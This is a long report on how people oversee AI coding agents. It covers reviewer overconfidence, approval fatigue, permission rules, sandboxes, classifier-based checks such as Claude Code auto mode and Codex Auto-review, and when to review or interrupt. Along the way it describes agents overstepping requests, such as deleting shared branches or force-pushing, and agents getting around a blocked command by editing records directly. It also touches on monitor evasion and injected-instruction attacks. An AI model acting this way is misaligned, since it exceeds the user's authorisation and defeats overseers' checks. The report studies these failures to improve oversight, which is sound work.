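Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

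*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found similar overconfidence in an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at that point in a program. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, about what guessing would give, but reported similar confidence in both.

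Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each review went wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. But in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five cases they did not see what that evidence meant, and in four others they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

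In one task, which resembled the billing firm's work, the agent had to add up members' charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could ask the agent to check the code, or test it with a cancelled charge, without finding the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. Choosing that test required thinking about what refunds are supposed to do.

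Nine of the twelve participants who encountered the refund defect fixed it. Only one of twelve fixed a defect in a timetable function, which merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers planted, and it would be unwise to apply it to code review in general. The functions were also far shorter than most real code changes.

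Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped them catch the ones they missed. Participants also went without typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed, which may be because they were reading and thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably predicted who would succeed. If that holds more widely, it would be hard to build software that detects a careless review by measuring how busy the reviewer is.

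Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. In an earlier interview, one user described a similar reaction, saying that discovering an AI system had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

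Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive. Only six people contributed the 11 tasks, so a few weak programmers could have produced the low figure. The two groups also met different mixtures of tasks, though the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Across the whole experiment, participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one.

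There is stronger evidence that participants improved between the two halves of the experiment. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% in the remaining three tasks. They did not check more often, but they were better at recognizing a defect when their checks exposed one. Practice may account for part of the gain, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

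### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls had taken over routine work and people watched for faults. Designers often automated a process because they considered its operators unreliable, but they still left those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including emergencies.

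Drawing on earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval requests have much the same weakness, because people must respond to each one but can do so without understanding it. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this account, although Anthropic counted requests and the older experiments measured minutes.

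Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use. An operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of monitoring. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A developer who returns to an agent after three hours has to get a similar feel for its work while it waits. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the people then monitoring automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running them manually, which their successors would never have the chance to learn.

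Even a skilled and alert operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if engineers use the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument applies less strictly to an agent's code, which reviewers can read and test afterwards at their own pace, but it applies quite well to a stream of approval requests that arrive in the middle of other work.

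Bainbridge recommended, among other things, that automatic systems should fail obviously. Silent defects are dangerous because they do the opposite.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this older work to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that current agents overwhelm users with rapid, dense output, which users must judge while pursuing their own goals. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer" because, over time, users get less practice at the thinking that good judgement requires.

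This claim combines tiredness with a loss of skill, which rest doesn't restore. The evidence for tiredness or habit is fairly good. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies of tasks such as writing essays with a language model. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that frequent users of agents caught fewer defects, but with 36 participants they could easily have missed a slow decline.

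Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which discourage scrutiny. The paper does not show that this has happened. But if a company had treated the testers' approvals in the experiment with planted commands as a mark of quality, it would have recorded 910 dangerous commands as acceptable.

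Their six groups of proposed remedies include deliberate friction, better decision design, training and scheduling. Deliberate friction might require a reviewer to record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to state which assumption an approval rests on. Under better decision design, the harness would save people's attention for choices that need judgement, group related actions and leave mechanical checks to software. Training would include regular work without AI, so that reviewers keep the skills they need. Scheduling would provide breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts for long runs.

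The fifth group concerns the reviewer's role. Reviewers should know the subject, gain nothing from approving the work and have no output targets that discourage careful reading. The company in the study by He and colleagues asked its engineers to double their output with AI, which gave its reviewers an incentive to read less carefully.

The last group of methods involves monitoring the reviewers. An organization could watch for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. It could also plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on these checks without reviewing any better.

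Anthropic's experiment was in effect a very large canary test, so such tests can reveal poor review. It is less certain that they improve it. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Some loss of trust in a coding agent might be healthy, but a reviewer who stops trusting it entirely has to check all of its work. If one correct task is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, an organization would also have to plant errors very often.

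Most of the other remedies also take time, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too heavily on AI. They propose all the remedies based on research in other fields and do not test them on people who oversee agents.

One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as a plan unfolds. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but argue that a tired reader may not use an explanation or may trust it too much. Kaufman and Murali offer some support for this, since written explanations of the assertions gave their programmers no overall benefit.

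A third objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training agents on people's preferences depends on the same human judgement that they believe is deteriorating.

A different objection is based on the planted commands. If a check misses 116 dangerous commands and people miss 910, it may be better to automate most of these decisions than to help people make them well. Mitchell and colleagues partly do this by proposing automatic checks for whatever needs no judgement. This reasoning doesn't apply to silent defects, which by definition pass every available automatic check.

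## Reducing approval requests with rules, sandboxes and automatic checks

If people approve most dangerous commands, asking them less often may reduce safety only slightly, as long as something else stops those commands. Engineers can replace approval requests in three main ways. Rules allow or forbid commands by their wording, sandboxes limit what any command can reach, and automatic checks use a language model to judge each action. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combine all three.

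### Rules

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require approval, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A firm that forbids every command for its cloud provider therefore can't exempt a harmless one with a narrower allow rule. Users can write rules in a settings file, but answering an approval request with "Yes, and don't ask again" is quicker. For a shell command, this saves an allow rule for all future sessions in the same repository.

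These rules compare text, so a rule against "git push", the command that uploads code changes to a shared server, doesn't match the same command with an option before "push". Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a rule is not a security boundary. An allow rule can also permit far more than its author intended. Python can run other programs, so a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows almost anything the user's account can do.

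Many users have rules that allow almost any shell command. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a program such as Python, which is much the same in practice. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either nearly everyone who wrote a rule allows almost anything, or about half of them do (24% of all users). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

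Narrow rules are tedious to maintain, which may be why people write broad ones. In an interview for *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, described curating lists of approved commands by hand and seeing the agent's combined commands rejected. A broad rule removes that work, but it also removes most of the oversight.

### Sandboxes

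The operating system enforces a sandbox, so its limits hold however the agent words a command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, which lets commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts. The file and network limits are both necessary, because an agent with an open network connection could send private files out, and an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%, since the harness had to ask only when a command needed to exceed the limits.

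Somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and work that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. OpenAI lists the destinations that Codex may reach from inside the company, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

The agent can still damage whatever is inside the sandbox or misuse a permitted connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a case in which files left the sandbox through an address that the product needed to work. The company concluded that permitting an address means permitting everything that can be done there. Isolation can also make an agent harder to observe. Customers' security software could not inspect the virtual machine in which Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, ran its code, so their administrators had to rely on event logs exported afterwards.

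At the billing firm, a sandbox could keep the agent away from the live database while it works on a private copy of the code. But it would be no help in deciding whether the agent should recalculate the 412 invoices. The developer would have to give the agent access to the database for that job, and the sandbox would then allow correct and incorrect refunds alike. It also wouldn't help with the discount error, which is in code the agent is free to edit.

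### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode gives such decisions to a second language model, the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it may take more initiative than the user wanted, make an honest mistake, follow malicious instructions hidden in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for the first two. In one internal incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

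Most actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches run automatically, as do commands that match a narrow allow rule. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as one for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Most edits inside the project folder also run automatically, since the user can review and reverse them through version control, the software that records changes to code.

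Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. First, the model gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model receives the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding, so only flagged actions incur the extra time and expense.

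The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where malicious instructions are most likely to appear. A separate filter screens those results before the agent reads them.

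Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when the agent's messages and the tool results were included. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen combination, the classifier can't tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels a job by its number looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since had the harness collect a few facts for the classifier, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether a code repository is public.

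After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block, so the user doesn't have to respond. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and approval requests return. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer these requests. In the March design, the harness ended such a run at the threshold. Anthropic has since changed this, and the agent now carries on without the blocked action, so repeated refusals in unattended runs no longer bring in a person.

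Users can override many of the classifier's refusals by telling the agent to go ahead, but they have to name the action and what makes it dangerous. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the classifier is meant to refuse even when the user asks. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". A deny rule is safer, because the classifier finds conversational limits by rereading the conversation, and a limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long session.

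This kind of check needs upkeep as well. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the servers already configured for its code as trusted. A company has to describe its other servers, its storage and its live systems in ordinary sentences, or the classifier will block routine work. Anthropic advises writing these descriptions as if for a new engineer. They are easier to write than text patterns, but a model has to interpret them. Each check also delays the action slightly, and some customers pay for the extra model use.

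### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The table converts Anthropic's percentages into approximate counts.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 | 850 | 40 |
| Overreaching actions missed, of 52 | 3 | 9 |
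| Attempts to send data out missed, of 1,000 | 18 | 57 |

The second stage reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but also caused more misses. The final false-negative rate was 17% on the 52 overreaching actions.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous, a figure invented for illustration. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with 850 harmless calls. Both stages together would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless calls. Five out of six refusals would still be mistaken, so it matters that the agent can usually find another way to proceed without involving the user.

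With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier let the agent force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made it worse overall.

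A classifier could correctly identify what a script does and still be unable to tell whether the user's request covered it. The developer at the billing firm asked the agent to fix a bug that overcharged customers. Running the script to refund the 412 customers could be part of that fix, or she might want to talk to the finance department first.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable check, Auto-review, in April 2026. Actions allowed by the sandbox and other permissions run without review. For any other action, a separate agent considers the request, the user's intent and the likely damage, then approves or refuses.

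Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. OpenAI estimates that stops fell roughly 200-fold overall.

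Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks actions that users would allow. This figure doesn't show how well it catches requests that should be refused, because a check that approved everything would have scored 100%. If users often approve by reflex, perhaps some of the requests in the sample should have been refused too. In a test with artificial cases of overreach, Auto-review stopped 90.3%.

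Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

### When the request is vague

Two independent tests examined what these checks do when the user's request leaves the limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or the degree of risk were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases.

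Part of the problem was that edits inside the project were not sent to the classifier. They made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When the command for deleting old files was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the project's records directly. Of the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of those that went beyond what was permitted and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

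*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Their permission checks let through 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. Using a stronger model for the checks did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code let fewer of these actions through, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the harness blocks any action when it gets no answer.

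In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent crossed a limit that was not stated in the request or in anything it had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
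|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. Adding a sentence that stated the limits reduced errors more than using a stronger model did. But Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits in advance, which moves some of the work from approval to planning.

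Calling the original approvals mistakes is a little harsh, since even a careful person with the same transcript might not have known about the unstated limits. The sensible response would have been to ask, but auto mode discourages that. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are uncertain, though they did not measure how many interruptions this would add.

Stating the limits did not remove every error. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them anyway. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the actions were small or reversible.

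### Effects that the command doesn't show

An automatic check, like a person answering an approval request, may have to evaluate a command whose text doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it removes files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but the source code and its history in another. A check that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

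Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace with the network switched off. It records changed files, attempted connections and access to passwords, and gives a language model a short report of these effects. The harness keeps the result if the model approves. Otherwise, the harness restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Of the 102 harmful tasks, 73 ended in harm when nothing checked the agent, 64 with auto mode, and 7 when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. These results don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because the agent and the classifier were other companies' models. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is still informative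 because both setups used the same models.

The effects report mainly reduced false alarms. Caper's own model blocked 62% of the harmless twins without the report and 1% with it. A version that predicted the effects from the code prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 62% of the twins. The sandbox adds about half a second to each approved command.

Caper can't undo anything outside the isolated copy. If the billing script ran against the live database, the refunds would go out before anyone had checked them. The firm could run it on a copy first and compare the 412 invoices before and after. That would show what the script does, but someone would still have to decide whether the new amounts were right.

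### Results from later tests and everyday use

Anthropic strengthened the classifier before making auto mode the default in August 2026. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. Across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would likely do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

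In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack using hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against recent Claude models with no check, so most of the protection came from the models' own resistance to these attacks. Auto-review had a clearer effect on an OpenAI model in Codex, where it reduced the share of successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

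The evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret because it covers only flagged sessions. In the comparison described earlier, in which users had chosen their own mode, serious unrequested harm was rarer in flagged auto-mode sessions (2.4%) than in flagged manual ones (6.3%), and the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic examined. But the comparison can't show which mode is safer unless we know what share of each mode's sessions was flagged. If, hypothetically, the systems flagged one auto-mode session in 100 and one manual session in 400, serious harm would turn up in 24 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions and about 16 of every 100,000 manual ones, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

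Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Much of this increase follows from the design, because replacing approval requests with an automatic check lengthens the time between interruptions even if the check approves everything. In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, working longer without interruption raises neglect tolerance only if the work stays acceptable throughout.

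Anthropic also says that at companies that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. The most productive developers may have been the ones who switched, so auto mode did not necessarily cause the increase. If it did, it also made more work for reviewers, who would have ten more pull requests to read each week on a team that used to submit 40.

### What people still check by hand

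In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) objects to any reliance on a model for protection because such checks are "non-deterministic by nature", so the same action may get a different verdict next time. Yang and colleagues found this variation when they put the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's check three times with the original requests. It missed 13, 10 and 16. Willison wants a sandbox that restricts files and network connections predictably.

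The August figures, in which 11% of dangerous commands still got through, did not change Willison's mind. He would rather work out how to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Anthropic partly agrees and recommends using sandboxes and automatic checks together. A check makes it less likely that a harmful action runs, while a sandbox limits the damage if one does. If an agent attempted ten dangerous actions in a year and the check missed 11% of them, about one would run. At the billing firm, that action might damage a folder that version control can restore, or issue $6,180 in mistaken refunds. The sandbox can prevent the refunds only while the agent doesn't need access to the live database.

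Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip approval, but in March it called the mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed do this. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. The manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their habits may not be typical.

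At Gusto, the check refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Claude Code lists refused actions in a separate tab, where the user can inspect them and let the agent retry. It doesn't list harmful actions that the check allowed, so the user has to look for those in the trace.

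## Choosing which cases and moments need a person

Rules, sandboxes and automatic checks determine which actions an agent may take. An organization must still decide how much of the finished work people should read and when they should interrupt an agent that is going wrong. People rarely have time to read everything, so it helps to focus their attention on the cases and moments where they are most likely to change the outcome.

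### The cheapest review that reaches a target

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as an optimization problem. Its framework, READY, comes from Scale AI, which evaluates AI models and supplies training data for them. An organization first defines success for a particular job and sets a target for reliability, the share of cases that come out right once the agent and any reviewers have finished. It also lists the oversight policies it would consider, such as reviewing every case in which the agent's stated confidence is below 80%.

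The organization then runs the agent on cases with known answers and uses some of them to find the policy that reaches the target with the least human involvement. It freezes that policy and tests it on the remaining cases. If the policy fails, the organization must not adjust it and retest it on the same cases, because it would then be fitting the policy to the test cases.

When people review only finished work, reliability has a simple formula:

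R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that come out right. If every review takes the same effort, the policy that requires the least effort accepts as many cases without review as it can while still reaching the target.

In an example with invented numbers, the billing firm's agent decides 1,000 refund requests a month and gets 800 right. Reviewers correctly decide 90% of the cases they see, and the firm wants 880 correct decisions a month.

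| How the firm picks cases | Cases reviewed | Agent's mistakes among them | Accepted and correct | Reviewed and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 800 | 160 | 160 | 720 |
| Lowest confidence, weakly informative | 500 | 130 | 430 | 450 |
| Lowest confidence, strongly informative | 200 | 100 | 700 | 180 |

The agent is equally accurate in all three rows, and each row ends with 880 correct decisions. The firm saves 600 reviews in the last row only because the agent's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, reviewing the least confident cases would be no better than reviewing cases at random.

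An overconfident agent's stated confidence can still help a firm choose which cases to review. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks tested. But if an agent reports 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, the firm can review everything below 97%. The choice depends on how well confidence ranks successes above failures, which researchers often measure with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

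The example also overstates the benefit of selective review, because it assumes reviewers have the same success rate in every row. With random selection, 640 of the 800 reviewed cases are already correct, so a reviewer who leaves those alone can reach 90% by fixing half of the mistakes. With strongly informative confidence, only 100 of the 200 reviewed cases are already correct. The reviewer must then fix 80% of the mistakes, and cases that are hard for the agent may be hard for people too. If reviewers fixed only 39% of these mistakes, the rate for silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the firm would end with 839 correct decisions. Reviewing all 1,000 cases at that rate would give 878.

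### Sixteen systems auditing patient records

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on a clinical audit with 750 cases. In one type of case, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer "yes", "no", "data missing" or "medically ambiguous", and it had to state its confidence. For each of 16 systems, the researchers used 375 cases to choose a confidence threshold and the other 375 to test it. They assumed that clinicians would get 90% of reviewed cases right.

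Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first 375 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the models to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4.

Both shares are surprisingly large, since by the simple formula, reviewing about 20% of cases at random would bring either system to 76%. READY requires more because a threshold that does well on one set of cases will often do worse on the next. Chatrath and colleagues therefore added a safety margin of five points, so each threshold had to reach 81% on the first half of the cases. On the second half, the lower end of a 95% confidence bound also had to reach 76%. Random review would need to cover 48% or 49% of cases to reach 81%. Using confidence to choose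 cases reduced that share by about nine percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

GLM-5.2 shows why a lower bound is useful. Its threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to people, and its estimated reliability on the second half was 76.2%, just above the target. But the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target, so the threshold did not qualify. Across all targets and systems in the study, 95% of policies qualified with the safety margin and only 46% without it.

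Comparisons at a single target can mislead, because a system that states only a few different confidence values offers only a few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed people to review 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 only 33.9%, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five confidence values and could meet the target only if people reviewed every case. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 does not seem to result from having too few thresholds. In hindsight, Sonnet 5 could have reached 80% reliability on the second half of the cases with 12.0% of them reviewed, while GPT-5.4 would have needed 29.3%.

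The type of answer, as well as confidence, can help show which cases need review. Chatrath and colleagues tried a policy that sent people every "missing data" or "ambiguous" answer, along with low-confidence answers of other kinds. On average, it needed slightly less review than confidence alone (48.9% compared with 53.0%), though they had expected it to waste effort. The reason was that "missing data" and "ambiguous" answers were wrong about half the time.

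Sonnet 5's policy accepted 264 of the 375 test cases without review, and the published figures imply that about 43 of those answers were wrong. The researchers knew the right answers, but a hospital would not, so it could discover such errors only by also checking a sample of the answers the agent was sure about. Without that sample, it could not tell whether the system's reliability had fallen since the test.

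### How much depends on the reviewer

No clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed the 90% success rate, then repeated the analysis with other values to test how much the results depended on it. When they lowered the rate to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. The highest target that any system could reach while leaving some cases unreviewed fell from at least 85% to 77.5%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, people would have had to review every case.

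The framework also calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which a policy qualifies. For the 76% target, that rate was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital whose clinicians got 75% of the reviewed cases right could therefore use Sonnet 5's policy but not GPT-5.4's. It would have to measure its clinicians on the cases the policy sends them, since they may do better on ordinary cases.

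The amount of review needed also depends on how success is defined. When Chatrath and colleagues added the requirement that the agent make no disqualifying procedural mistake, average review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The gap between the two systems narrowed, with Sonnet 5 needing 41.6% and GPT-5.4 46.9%.

### When to step in during a run

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes is too late to prevent damage done halfway through. But an agent that makes a mistake may correct it without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 traces of agents browsing websites, editing documents and working across several applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark.

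The traces contained 1,403 errors, and the agents corrected 725 of them (52%). The rate was 55% in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks, though different models performed the two sets of tasks. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

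If a person steps in at every error, about half of the interruptions are unnecessary. Many would also come too late, since the agent may have recovered before the person has finished reading the trace. But if the person waits, the agent may build further work on the mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an unchecked assumption at the second step can affect every later step, usually with no record that the agent was unsure. At the billing firm, a developer who waits two steps may find that the agent has already closed a file it opened by mistake, but if she waits twenty, it may have rewritten the invoicing code around a discount rule that doesn't exist.

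Ideally, a person would step in only for errors that the agent won't correct. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict whether an agent will correct an error, using patterns from past recoveries and a language model's assessment of the current error. Its input is the task and up to five steps, ending at the error. They compared it with a language model asked directly for the same prediction and with adapted versions of four existing monitoring methods, AgentForesight, PrefixGuard, Sentry and Wink. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts for the 238 test errors, all from desktop tasks. The agents corrected 144 of these errors and left 94 uncorrected.

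| Method | Uncorrected errors flagged, of 94 | Corrected errors flagged, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| ReCoF | 65 | 30 |
| Language model asked directly | 51 | 26 |
| PrefixGuard | 49 | 52 |
| Wink | 42 | 32 |
| Sentry | 36 | 18 |
| AgentForesight | 30 | 11 |

ReCoF did best overall, but it would not have interrupted the agent for 29 of the 94 lasting errors, and almost a third of its interruptions would have been unnecessary. Its accuracy was between 74% and 77%, depending on the agent's model, compared with 56% to 67% for always predicting that the agent would recover. These results also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in a live run, because the researchers told each method where the error was, whereas live software would first have to detect it.

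An agent's own confidence may be more useful for choosing which tasks need a person than for deciding when to step in. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small model estimated at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. In three simulated environments, the AUROC of these estimates was between 0.46 and 0.58, close to chance. Training raised it to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output clearly outperformed the trained model in two of the three environments. In live runs, the trained agent's estimates could show from the first step which tasks it would probably fail. They were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which is the information someone watching a run needs.

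### Whether stepping in helps

Duan and colleagues predicted which errors would last but did not intervene in any of them. Correctly predicting a failure doesn't guarantee that an intervention will prevent it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the problem with three rates. An agent fails on a share p of its tasks. Intervention rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and derails a share d of those that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is then

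p × r − (1 − p) × d

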